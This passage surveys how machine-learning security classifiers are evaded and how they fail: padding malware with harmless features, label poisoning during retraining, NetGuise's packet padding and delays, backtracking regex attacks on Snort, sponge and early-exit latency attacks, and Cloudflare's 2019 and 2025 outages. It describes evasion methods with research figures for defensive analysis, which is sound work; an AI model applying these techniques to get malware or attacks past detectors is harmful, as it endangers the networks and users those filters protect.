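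Suppose a program has two suspicious features worth 5 and 3 points, and the detector blocks anything above 4. The program scores 8. If the attacker adds ten harmless features worth −0.5 each, the score drops to 3 and the detector lets the program through, although both suspicious features are still there.

A detector that used only the largest weight would give this program a score of 5 however much harmless content the attacker added. Such a detector is monotone, meaning that adding features can never lower the score. But harmless features can't lower a legitimate program's score either, so a disk-encryption tool with one suspicious feature might also score 5. An earlier monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate for this reason. Some of the models Microsoft uses to examine metadata in the cloud are monotone, and other models there can make up for their weaknesses.

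Herzog and colleagues designed a detector called MalSets to avoid most of this loss. A text encoder turns each feature into a list of numbers, and a neural network processes each list separately. MalSets then keeps the largest value at each position across all the features. Only the final stage, which turns those values into a score, has to be monotone, so the earlier network can learn more complicated patterns, which makes the detector more accurate.

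In a 30-month test on Android apps, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets, and its F1 score under attack was the highest of all the detectors. Its text encoder also lets it use features that were not in its training data. A detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores such features, which made up 85% of the distinct features in the test period after one year of training data.

These attacks only added content. An attacker who removes or disguises suspicious features could still lower the score. The method also applies only to features that form a set, such as a list of permissions. Windows detectors also use other measurements, such as how often each byte value occurs, and added content can raise or lower those.

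### EMBER2024 and its evasive files

Malware detectors often do well in tests because the test files resemble the training files. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released data on 3.2 million files from 2023 and 2024, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. They trained a detector made of decision trees on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, but they note that many detection tasks require a rate below 0.1%.

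They also collected a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal had all missed at first. At least five unrelated products detected each file when VirusTotal scanned it again a month or more later. This table shows how the detector did on three groups of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. The score is roughly the average precision across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect:

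| Malware | Malicious files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.572 |

The drop from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because precision falls when malware is rarer. But malware from unfamiliar families was rarer still, and the classifier's score on it was much higher, so the challenge files were harder to detect. The chance that the classifier rated a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on how common malware is, fell only from 99.7% to 95.4%.

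Even the challenge set leaves out the most successful malware, because a malicious file that every product still missed at the second scan would have been labeled "harmless".

### Robustness and its cost

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 static detectors for Windows programs. They trained each detector on files from 2017 or earlier and tested it on other files from the same collection, on files from 2019 to 2022, and on malware modified to evade detection. The attacks used up to 500 queries per file and either changed a small part of the file or added content, in some cases several megabytes from harmless programs.

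The robustness score below is the share of modified malware still detected, averaged over changes of increasing size. The times are calculated from the benchmark's speed score, e^−t, where t is the average number of seconds per file on a desktop processor:

| Detector | F1, same period | F1, later files | Robustness | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 s |
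| BBDnn, a neural network that reads 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 s |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 s |
| BBDnn with randomised smoothing | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 s |
| MalConv with randomised smoothing | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 s |

MalConv matched the decision trees on files from the same period but did far worse on later files and modified malware. The decision trees used features that experts had chosen, such as header fields and imported functions. Extracting those features made the trees slower than the neural networks, but their 0.14 seconds is still a short wait for someone opening a program.

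BBDnn may owe some of its robustness to reading only 100 KB of each file, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the added content probably fell outside those 100 KB and so had no effect on the score. An attacker who knew the limit could try to place harmless content within it and move suspicious parts beyond it.

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a file, in this case made by deleting bytes, and takes the majority verdict. It can guarantee that changing a limited number of bytes won't alter the result. But large additions can exceed the limit, and the smoothed detectors in the table were less robust than the originals. They were also about a hundred times slower, because they classified 100 copies of each file. Three seconds per file would fit within Defender's 10-second hold, but proving the guarantee would take about 4,000 copies.

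A faster alternative divides the file into pieces, classifies each one, and takes a vote. Some versions were as quick as an ordinary neural network because each piece was small. BBDnn's robustness fell to between 0.45 and 0.58 with this method, probably because many of the pieces came from the harmless programs the attacker had added.

With adversarial training, the extra computation happens before deployment. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) cites an experiment in which adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks from 90% to 5% but made training take 8 to 12 times as long. Ponte and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because even the fastest published version had needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files. A company that retrains often would have to repeat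 much of that work.

Newer training data may help too. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) used five attack programs to modify tens of thousands of malware files. Of the files that the 2018 EMBER detector had originally caught, 98.35% in the first collection and 92.20% in the second evaded it after modification. That detector was already outdated. Before any changes, it caught only 42.1% of the first collection, while the EMBER2024 detector caught 97.6%. The newer detector and most leading antivirus products were much harder to evade.

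Differences between the tests may explain why these evasion rates look inconsistent with the decision trees' robustness score of 0.80. Košťál and Jureček kept the most evasive version that any of their programs produced. Their threshold was meant to keep false positives below 0.1%, which makes evasion easier than the 1% Ponte and colleagues allowed. Košťál and Jureček also didn't check whether the modified malware still worked, so some of the files counted as successes may have been broken.

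Retraining on modified malware helps only if the labels are correct. When Košťál and Jureček added modified malware labelled as harmless, equal to 0.5% of the training data, the share of attacks that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A company that takes its labels from other antivirus products could also mislabel any malware that those products all miss.

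## Judging a connection from its first packets

A filter has to decide whether to block a network connection before all the data has gone through, whereas antivirus software can examine a complete file. Some classifiers therefore decide after the first few packets, the small units in which networks carry data, so an evader only has to disguise those packets. NetGuise, a program published in 2026, does this by making packets larger and delaying them.

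### What encryption leaves visible

Cloudflare can search web requests for suspicious text because it decrypts them for the site. Most other equipment along the route can't read the encrypted packets it forwards, but it can measure each packet's size and direction, and the time since the previous packet.

Packet sizes and the gaps between packets can help distinguish types of traffic. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) used recordings of VPN traffic in which packets averaged 196 bytes in voice calls and 685 in video streams. Chat packets were only slightly larger than voice packets but arrived ten times further apart.

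Wu and colleagues tested four classifiers that use such measurements. The classifiers correctly identified 84% to 91% of connections from the first 10 packets and about 95% to 99% from the first 30. Three of the four did worse with 100 packets than with 30. The researchers attribute this to noise from the bulk data that follows the opening exchange.

### Deciding while the connection continues

A filter that judges a connection from its first 30 packets has to forward them while it collects evidence, so it can block only the packets that come after its verdict. A firewall can hold a web request in memory until it has read enough of it, but the filter can't hold all 30 packets because many of them are replies to earlier ones. If it held the first packet, the server would have nothing to answer. Thirty full-sized packets carry up to 45 KB, more than enough for a file of stolen passwords, and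 100 carry up to 150 KB.

Slower systems let through far more. Amaral, Moro and Malheiro (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, describe a system that collected summaries of connections every 60 seconds and then took another 21 seconds to block an attack.

Designers have to choose which features to measure and how many packets to wait for. In *CATO*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for choosing both together, because the best features for five packets may not be the best for 50. Testing every combination of six possible features and up to 50 packets (2⁶ × 50 = 3,200) took them five days. They estimate that the same test with 25 features would take more than 7,000 years.

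Their program, CATO, therefore tests only about 50 combinations. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to predict which combination is worth trying next. For each combination, it builds a complete classifier and measures its accuracy and speed. It then returns the combinations that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

One test was to recognise 28 types of internet-connected device. A standard method that used the first 10 packets reached an F1 score of 0.970 after 7.9 seconds. CATO found a set of features that needed only three packets and reached 0.979 after 0.1 seconds. Nearly all of the time saved came from waiting for fewer packets. A version that used seven packets needed about 2 microseconds of processor time per connection, so a faster processor would hardly have shortened the delay.

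The handshake that opens a TCP connection, the kind most websites use, takes three packets. If CATO's count includes the handshake, this classifier classified the connection before the device had sent any data, presumably from settings that differ between manufacturers. Malware on an ordinary laptop might have the same settings as other programs. Wan and colleagues also didn't test the classifier against anyone trying to evade it, who would have had to disguise only three packets.

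### Memory for every open connection

A classifier that needs 30 packets has to store each open connection's earlier packets until the thirtieth arrives. By Little's law, a classifier that receives 100,000 new connections a second and keeps each in memory for a minute holds 6 million at a time.

A server has room for this, but a network switch, the device that forwards packets between parts of a network, has much less memory. One processing pipeline of the Tofino 2, a programmable switch, has about 200 megabits. The table shows how many connections it could track if it used all of that memory for nothing else. The first two rows assume 32 bits per packet for size, direction and time, and the others describe two systems that store a compressed summary:

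| Stored for each connection | Bits | Most connections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 packets | 3,200 | 62,500 |
| 30 packets | 960 | 208,000 |
| Brain-on-Switch summary | 72 | 2.8 million |
| Smallest Pegasus summary | 32 | 6.3 million |

When a switch runs out of memory, it judges new connections with a less accurate classifier. In *Brain-on-Switch*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested their system with 2,000 new connections a second. Depending on the task, between 1.4% and 5.2% of connections got no space in memory. The switch judged these one packet at a time, using a model with an F1 score between 0.33 and 0.76, compared with more than 0.92 for the whole system. An attacker could presumably make this happen more often by opening many connections.

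### Classifiers inside switches

Switches are attractive places to run a classifier despite their small memory, because all the traffic already passes through them. A Tofino 1 switch can forward 6.4 terabits a second. Each packet goes through a fixed series of stages, 12 in the Tofino 1 and 20 in the Tofino 2. In each stage the switch looks up parts of the packet in a table and performs a simple action, such as adding two numbers. It can't multiply or divide, and it can access each stored value only once per packet. Because of these limits, any program that fits runs at the switch's full speed.

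Decision trees suit this design because they consist of comparisons. Suppose a tree first asks whether the largest packet so far had at least 1,024 bytes. If not, the connection is harmless. If so, the tree asks whether the shortest gap between packets was under 10 milliseconds, and calls the connection harmless if it was and suspicious if it wasn't. The switch can do this with three tables. The first turns the packet size into a 0 or a 1, the second does the same for the gap, and the third looks up the pair:

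| Large packet? | Short gap? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | harmless |
| 1 | 1 | harmless |
| 1 | 0 | suspicious |

The switch also does the comparisons by table lookup. Every size from 1,024 to 2,047 begins with a 1 when written as an 11-bit binary number, so one table entry that ignores the other ten digits covers them all. A threshold of 1,000 would need three entries. A larger tree needs more entries and codes, but still no arithmetic.

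The hard part is calculating the features. An average requires division, and a standard deviation is harder still. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier system that estimated these statistics only when the packet count reached a power of two (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on), so a mistake at the 8th packet remained until the 16th.

Their own system avoids this by running a small neural network on the sizes and timing of the last eight packets. It adds up the results as the connection continues, and if the total is still inconclusive, it sends the connection to a larger model on a separate server. It sends at most about 5% of connections there. Under heavy load, the first packets of those connections can wait up to 2 seconds.

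*Pegasus* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits larger networks into a switch. A network's weights don't change after training, so Pegasus does the multiplications in advance and stores the results in tables. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 possible combinations, too many to store for every part of a network, so Pegasus groups similar inputs and stores one result per group. In the paper's example, the inputs 3 and 7 fall into a group centred on 2 and 7.5, so for the function 0.4x + 1 the switch returns 1.8 and 4 instead of the exact 2.2 and 3.8.

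These approximations lowered accuracy by an average of about one percentage point. In an idealised comparison, the switch handled more than 600 times as much traffic as four graphics cards running the exact models. The table gives F1 scores on three sets of recorded traffic:

| Model | Input | File-sharing programs | Device activity | VPN traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (Leo) | Simple statistics | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
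| Pegasus, medium network | Sizes and timing | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pegasus, large network | 60 bytes of each packet | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The biggest improvement came when the network received bytes from the packets themselves, so the richer input may have contributed as much as the larger model.

These tests sorted ordinary traffic into types. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on normal traffic and used it to detect malware and flooding attacks. Depending on the dataset, it rated a random attack as more unusual than a random normal connection 89% to 99% of the time. That is a good result for attacks that weren't in its training data, but it doesn't show how many attacks the switch would catch at the very low false positive rate that blocking requires.

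### How NetGuise disguises a connection

NetGuise deals with censorship. A government's filter blocks some applications and allows others, and a user tries to make a blocked one look like an allowed one. Many people would be glad to see the classifier fail here, because the user may be someone trying to read banned news.

The user runs a program that sends traffic through a relay beyond the censor. The program and the relay each add padding to the packets they send, or delay them. They can't shrink, split, reorder, add or remove packets. Over the first 30 packets, they can add at most 30% more data and 50% more time. NetGuise decides how to spend these two budgets:

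1. The user chooses an allowed application, such as video streaming. From recorded streaming connections, NetGuise picks one that the current connection could be made to resemble. It favours recordings with larger packets, longer gaps and a similar sequence of directions.
2. A small transformer network compares the two connections and gives each packet two numbers between 0 and 1, one for padding and one for delay.
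3. NetGuise converts the first number, p, into bytes of padding with the formula p × min(M − s, B). M is the largest packet the network allows, s is the packet's current size and B is what remains of the padding budget. It calculates the delay in a similar way.

A p of 0.5 adds 450 bytes to a 218-byte packet when the maximum is 1,500 bytes and the remaining budget is 900. The first step matters because the changes go in only one direction. NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 68.9% when it used a random recording of the chosen application.

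The transformer learns from classifiers that the evader trains, and NetGuise never queries the censor's classifier. It is therefore a transfer attack, like those on Gmail's private model.

The limits on added data and delay are too tight for one kind of traffic to imitate another completely. Wu and colleagues use one class of recorded traffic, C2 (command and control), to represent the proxies and tunnels that censors block. C2 packets average 218 bytes, and 30% more data would raise that only to 283, while video streaming packets average 685. Yet 86% of disguised C2 connections passed as streaming. Disguised voice calls passed as chat 79% of the time, although even with the full delay their packets came about seven times as fast as those of real chat. The classifiers evidently depend on details that a few well-chosen changes can alter.

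### Knowing the packets in advance

Those success rates assume that NetGuise knows all 30 packets before it changes the first. This is rarely possible in a live connection, for the same reason that the filter can't hold 30 packets back. Wu and colleagues therefore treat these results as an upper bound and ran a second test, in which NetGuise knew only the packets so far and couldn't revise earlier decisions. The classifier gave its verdict after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 packets, and the table gives the averages:

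| Test | VPN traffic | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| All packets known, passed as chosen application | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Packet by packet, passed as chosen application | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Packet by packet, given any wrong label | 56.3% | 41.9% |

Without knowledge of later packets, NetGuise lost more than half of its success rate on VPN traffic and nearly all of it on mobile apps, whose opening packets vary much more. It still did better on average than the older method BAP, which adds the same prepared changes to every connection and passed as the chosen application 15.5% of the time on VPN traffic and 4.1% on mobile apps. The last row probably includes some connections that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway, since it is less accurate after only a few packets.

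NetGuise takes about a millisecond per connection on a graphics card to decide what to change, so computing time isn't a serious problem for the evader.

### Longer windows and features that can't change

Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of defence on the VPN traffic, again with all 30 packets known in advance. One extends the observation window, and the other ignores features that NetGuise can alter:

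| Classifier uses | F1 on ordinary traffic | Passed as chosen application | Given any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| 30 packets, direction and timing | 62.1% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| 30 packets, direction only | 41.5% | 2.7% | 7.4% |

A longer window works because NetGuise changed only the first 30 packets. The remaining packets still look like the original application, and the classifier measures 20 of them with a window of 50, or 70 with a window of 100. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stays high, but the decision comes later. For the devices in the CATO study, waiting for 50 packets took more than a minute. Tracking 100 packets also takes over three times as much memory as tracking 30, unless the classifier summarises them. A connection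 that ends after 40 packets is over before the classifier decides.

The evader could respond by disguising 100 packets, which Wu and colleagues didn't test. The program would have to pad and delay more of the connection but would otherwise work the same way. Some of the benefit of a longer window therefore depends on the evader not knowing the window's length.

Padding can't fool a classifier that ignores packet sizes, though delays still can. If the classifier ignores timing as well, it has only the packets' directions, which NetGuise can't change, so it gives each connection the same label before and after the disguise. It would mislabel the same 7.4% of connections without the disguise. But sizes and timing also distinguish a voice call from a video stream, so a classifier without them mislabels many ordinary connections. Some of these mistakes would confuse two harmless applications,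 which wouldn't matter to a filter that allows both. Others would probably lead the filter to block harmless traffic.

Adversarial training also helped, cutting the share that passed as the chosen application from 82.4% to 43.5% after four rounds in which both sides retrained. Half of that drop came in the first round, and only 3.3 percentage points came in the fourth. Wu and colleagues warn that a classifier strict enough to catch the rest might block more legitimate traffic.

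A filter could also decide early and keep checking. Brain-on-Switch already updates its verdict with every packet, using only a short summary of each connection. Anyone evading the filter would then have to disguise the whole connection. But the switch would have to keep each summary in memory longer, and a late verdict can't recover data that has already gone through.

### From censorship to security filtering

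Wu and colleagues tested NetGuise only against censors' classifiers, so its success rates may not apply to security filters. But NetGuise would suit malware, because it requires control of both ends of a connection, and a malware author controls the program on the infected machine and the server that sends it instructions.

In some ways the malware author has an easier task than the user evading a censor, because the author can design the opening exchange and so know its packets in advance, while the user has to carry whatever packets a browser or a call produces. The author could also insert meaningless messages to change the sequence of directions, which would weaken the direction-only defence. If a filter blocks only traffic it recognises as malicious, the author can evade it with any harmless label, so the rates for any wrong label are more relevant than those for passing as a chosen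 application.

The defender can also use other evidence, such as the reputation of the server's address. NetGuise leaves the start of the encrypted session unchanged, including details that identify the software that opened it. A connection with the packet sizes of a video app but the opening message of a different program would look suspicious. A company can also decrypt traffic on its own network or install security software on its computers, which is harder for a censor to do across a whole country.

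False alarms would be a greater problem for a security filter than these tests suggest, because C2 makes up 42% of the connections in the VPN recordings, far more than on any normal network.

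## When the classifier is overloaded or fails

An attacker doesn't have to disguise an attack if the classifier is overloaded or has stopped working. In 2006, researchers overloaded an intrusion detector by sending it one packet every three seconds, and it missed all 300 attacks they sent during that time. Cloudflare's own updates, not attackers, caused its best-known failures, in 2019 and 2025. The updates reached its whole network within seconds because the company had built its systems to react quickly to new threats.

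### Pattern matching that backtracks

Operators plan capacity from the average amount of computation an item needs. In an algorithmic complexity attack, the attacker looks for an input that makes a program do far more work than that. Many firewalls and intrusion detectors search traffic for text patterns written as regular expressions, and some of the programs that match these patterns can be extremely slow on certain inputs.

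Take the pattern "any text, then any text, then an equals sign". One "any text" would be enough, but this kind of redundancy is easy to overlook in a long rule. A request without an equals sign can't match the pattern. A backtracking program finds this out only after trying every way to divide the request between the two pieces of "any text", and then starting again from the second character, the third and so on. For a request of n characters, the number of combinations is

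(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) / 6

That makes 1,771 combinations for 20 characters and about 168 million for 1,000. Doubling the length of a long request multiplies the work by about eight. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports 4,067 steps for a nearly identical pattern and a 20-character text. This is higher than 1,771 because each combination takes more than one step.

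The computer scientist Ken Thompson published a solution in 1968. His method reads the text once and tracks every point in the pattern that a match could have reached so far. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

### The Snort experiment of 2006

*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) showed that backtracking could stop Snort from detecting intrusions. Snort is an open-source intrusion detector that had more than 150,000 active users at the time. It compares packets with hand-written rules. A rule can contain several conditions, some of which apply only to the text after the previous match. Snort therefore has to backtrack, retrying the later conditions for every place where an earlier one matched.

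Smith and colleagues explain this with an invented rule that looks for `fmt=mp3`, `player=`, `.exe` and finally `overflow`. Suppose a packet contains three copies of each of the first three strings but no `overflow`. Snort tries all 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations and searches for `overflow` each time. Because each search also reads the rest of the packet, the work grows with the fourth power of the packet's length.

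About 8% of Snort's roughly 3,800 rules had this weakness to some degree. Snort took 20.6 seconds per gigabyte of average traffic, or 31 microseconds for a full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes. At the rate Smith and colleagues measured for their strongest attack, a packet of that size took about 3 seconds, 96,000 times as long. When Snort joined two such packets before matching them, the slowdown reached a factor of 1.5 million.

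They then tested the attack on a running copy of Snort. Over five minutes, they launched 300 copies of an attack that Snort normally recognised, while other packets kept Snort busy:

| Packets sent to slow Snort down | Bandwidth (kilobits per second) | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 0.4 | 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 1.6 | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 2.4 | 4 |
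| One every 3 seconds | 4.0 | 0 |
| Twenty at the start | 0.8 | 0 |

The network also carried 10 megabits a second of ordinary traffic, so even the 4 kilobits a second in the fifth row added only 0.04%. A limit on traffic volume would not have stopped the attack. Snort's processor use was high, but its only alerts were occasional warnings about a different kind of activity.

Snort monitored the network passively in this test, so the packets it could not examine in time still reached their destination. An inline system that falls behind may instead drop packets, in which case the same attack causes an outage.

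The remedy was to have Snort record which conditions had already failed at which positions, a technique called memoization. In the example with three copies of each string, this cuts the checks from 43 to 13, and two further improvements cut them to 5. Attack packets then took at most 8.5 times as long to process as average traffic, and Snort again detected all 300 attacks. The change increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1% and didn't alter which packets matched a rule.

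Other researchers had suggested aborting any check that took too long or restarting the detector. Either would keep traffic moving but let an attacker cause gaps in detection at will. Snort's developers adopted memoization, and the Linux distributor Gentoo told its users to upgrade. Backtracking remained a problem for other rule languages. *Robust and Fast Pattern Matching for Intrusion Detection*, from 2010, reports that a single rule could slow a detector to nearly one packet a second.

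### Cloudflare's accidental version

At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a new firewall rule against cross-site scripting. The rule contained two adjoining pieces of "any text", as in the example above. Ordinary requests were enough to trigger the backtracking, and within minutes the rule had exhausted every processor core that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network. Visitors to its customers' sites got error pages, and at one point the company had lost 80% of its traffic.

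The rule was in log mode, so it couldn't block anyone, but it used as much processor time as a blocking rule. Cloudflare's automated tests had checked which requests the rule matched but not how long it took. Engineers had also accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use a few weeks earlier, while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time.

Cloudflare released most software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, a process that could take hours or days. It exempted firewall rules from this process so that it could respond to new attacks, and its configuration system typically delivered a change to every machine in about 2.3 seconds. When the network failed, the engineers at first suspected an attack. They had trouble reaching their own control panel because it depended on the same network.

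At 14:07 they switched off the firewall worldwide, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. They restored the firewall at 14:52. The incident therefore involved two kinds of failure. Many visitors couldn't reach the sites for 27 minutes, and then for about 45 minutes they could, but the firewall wasn't checking their requests.

Graham-Cumming reports that Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 managed rules and decided to replace the backtracking program with one that has a guaranteed limit on running time. It also planned to release rules in stages, except in emergencies.

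### Models that work harder on some inputs

Some neural networks also do more work for certain inputs. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a network use as much time or energy as possible. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), these inputs increased the time and energy used by language models about thirtyfold in white-box attacks. In a black-box test, one input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds.

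A translation model produces its output piece by piece until it generates an end marker, so an input that leads to a longer output takes more time. Other sponge examples target hardware that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes images that leave fewer zeros among a network's intermediate values, so the hardware can skip fewer multiplications. Ordinary graphics cards generally don't skip individual zeros, which limits this attack to certain equipment.

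Early-exit networks are another target. They have several classifiers at different depths and stop as soon as one is confident enough. Suppose 90% of items exit after a tenth of the full computation and the rest need all of it. The average item then takes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 of the full computation. If an attacker's inputs never exit early, each takes about 5.3 times as much computation as the average item.

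DeepSloth, an attack published in 2021, did this by changing images so that the early classifiers stayed uncertain. Some language networks instead exit when several classifiers in a row agree. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that a later attack, SAME, makes consecutive classifiers disagree. Neither attack can make a network do more than its full computation. An operator with enough processors for that full computation would be safe, but would lose the savings that early exits were supposed to bring.

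*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of these attacks increase the number of intermediate items that reach a stage requiring heavy computation. The input still looks ordinary and has a normal size. For example, a program that finds objects in pictures first proposes many possible outlines and then compares them to remove duplicates. An attacker can alter a picture so that the program proposes thousands of false outlines to compare.

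Gu and colleagues recommend a work budget, a fixed limit on how many items can enter the computation-heavy stage. Limiting the number of final results wouldn't help, because the program would already have done the comparisons. The drawback of a budget is that the system needs a rule for items that exceed it. A security classifier usually either lets such items through without a full check or blocks them.

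More work doesn't always cause a comparable delay. In one of the attacks that Gu and colleagues review, the number of proposed outlines rose 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. They also report that Monteuuis and colleagues tested four such attacks on 15 models. The attacks did not work when transferred to other versions or sizes of a model, so an attacker without access to the exact model may achieve little. Each of three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of objects the program reported.

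Most of this research concerns images and language, but security cascades have the same structure as early-exit networks. In the Brain-on-Switch system, for instance, the switch sends at most about 5% of connections to a larger model on a separate server. We can infer from this design that if an attacker could make four times as many connections inconclusive, the server would need four times the capacity, or some connections would have to wait or go without the larger model's classification.

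Microsoft Defender releases a suspicious file if its cloud service doesn't return a verdict in time, so overloading that service could also let malware run. But the attacker would have to overload a service built for billions of queries a day.

### Why fixed-size models are harder to slow down

Sponge examples can add very little computation to a model whose work per input is fixed or capped. The network behind Cloudflare's WAF Attack Score receives the same number of inputs however long the request is. Magika's network also reads a fixed number of bytes, and a decision tree applies at most as many tests as its longest branch contains.

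The steps that prepare the input are less predictable. Long requests and cache misses slow Cloudflare's scoring, but these effects are modest and easy to plan for.

Decoding can be a bigger problem. A firewall that removes layers of encoding needs a limit on how many it will remove, because the sender decides how many there are. Antivirus programs that unpack or emulate files need similar limits, because a small file can produce an enormous amount of data or repeat a calculation indefinitely. These limits prevent overload, but they leave any content beyond them uninspected.

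Many programs store statistics in a hash table, which uses a formula to decide where each entry goes. If an attacker chooses names or addresses that the formula assigns to the same place, the program has to search through all of them for each lookup. Smith and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown this could overwhelm another intrusion detector, Bro. Adding a secret random value to the formula makes such collisions much harder to prepare, and would also protect ibHH.

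### The outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detector failed for a different reason. The detector reads a feature file, which defines the features its model uses to judge requests. Cloudflare generated a new file from a database every five minutes and sent it to every server in its network so the detector could keep up with new bots.

The software that read the file accepted at most 200 features. It reserved memory for them in advance, which is faster than allocating it while a visitor waits. The model used only about 60 features, so 200 seemed more than enough.

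Then Cloudflare changed the access permissions in its database. The query that produced the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in, so after the change it also returned columns from a second, underlying database, and the file contained duplicates. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled in size and exceeded 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the second database must have added more than one row per feature, but the company doesn't explain this.

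On the newer of Cloudflare's two proxies, the program checked the limit but had no way to handle a file that exceeded it, so it crashed. This is how the day went:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:20 to 11:28 | Visitors start to see error pages |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:48 | Cloudflare confirms the problem publicly, and some customers begin to bypass its network |
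| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the impact by moving two internal services off the newer proxy |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new feature files |
| 14:30 | An earlier file reaches the network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare's account gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start. Counting from either time, the main disruption lasted more than three hours, although Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) later gave its length as about two hours and ten minutes.

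The failure was confusing at first because it came and went. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, describes how the same site could work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers suspected a large attack, especially when the company's separately hosted status page also went down, apparently by coincidence.

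The crashes also slowed the remaining traffic, because Cloudflare's systems used a lot of processor time automatically collecting debugging information about each unexpected error. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard.

### Errors on one proxy and zeros on the other

The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Low scores mean that a request probably comes from a bot, so customers who blocked requests with low scores turned away real visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

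The older proxy failed closed for some sites and continued as normal for others because of a default score that probably nobody had chosen for this purpose. If the default had been high, the same customers would have let every bot through. A default score acts as a failure policy, so customers who write rules based on the score need to know the default.

Other Cloudflare products responded differently that day. Its email security service temporarily lost a source of information about senders' addresses, so it detected less spam but continued to deliver mail. Its login service, Access, blocked everyone who tried to log in and showed them an error page. Both responses were appropriate, because missed spam usually does little harm, while a login service that let everyone in would defeat its purpose.

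### Choosing between open, closed and stale

In spring 2026, Cloudflare completed a programme of changes intended to prevent a repeat of such outages, including the one on 5 December 2025. Its systems now fail stale where possible. Where they can't, Cloudflare has decided for each product whether to fail open or closed. If the bot detector now received an unreadable feature file, it would reject the file and keep using the old one, or let traffic through if there were no old file.

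The three responses have different effects depending on what went wrong:

| Response | After a bad update | When processors are exhausted | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Visitors can't reach the site | Visitors can't reach the site | An outage |
| Fail open | Traffic passes without this check | Traffic passes without this check | A way past the classifier |
| Fail stale | The previous version keeps working | Doesn't help | A slightly outdated classifier |

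Failing stale would have been the best choice on 18 November. Engineers repaired the system at 14:30 by sending out an earlier file anyway, and a file from 11:00 would have been three and a half hours old by then. Cloudflare says it had left bot models unchanged for months between updates, which suggests a few hours would have made little difference to accuracy. The system also has to raise an alarm, because a file left in place for weeks after an unnoticed failure would be worse.

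The choice between open and closed depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let p be the share of requests that are malicious, L the average loss when one gets through and V the average value of serving a legitimate request. If the classifier is the only defence, failing open is better when

pL < (1 − p)V

If one request in 10,000 is malicious, letting every request through when the classifier is overloaded or fails does less harm than blocking them all, unless an attack does more harm than blocking 9,999 legitimate requests. That threshold falls to 99 legitimate requests if one in 100 is malicious, and to about 2.3 if 30% of requests come from unwanted bots.

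Bot traffic is common, but a single bot request usually does little damage. Copying a page of a shop's catalogue harms the shop far less than stealing its database. It is therefore reasonable for the bot detector to fail open on most pages, though a login page where bots test stolen passwords may be an exception. In December 2025, Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed, which would let a site treat its login page differently from other pages.

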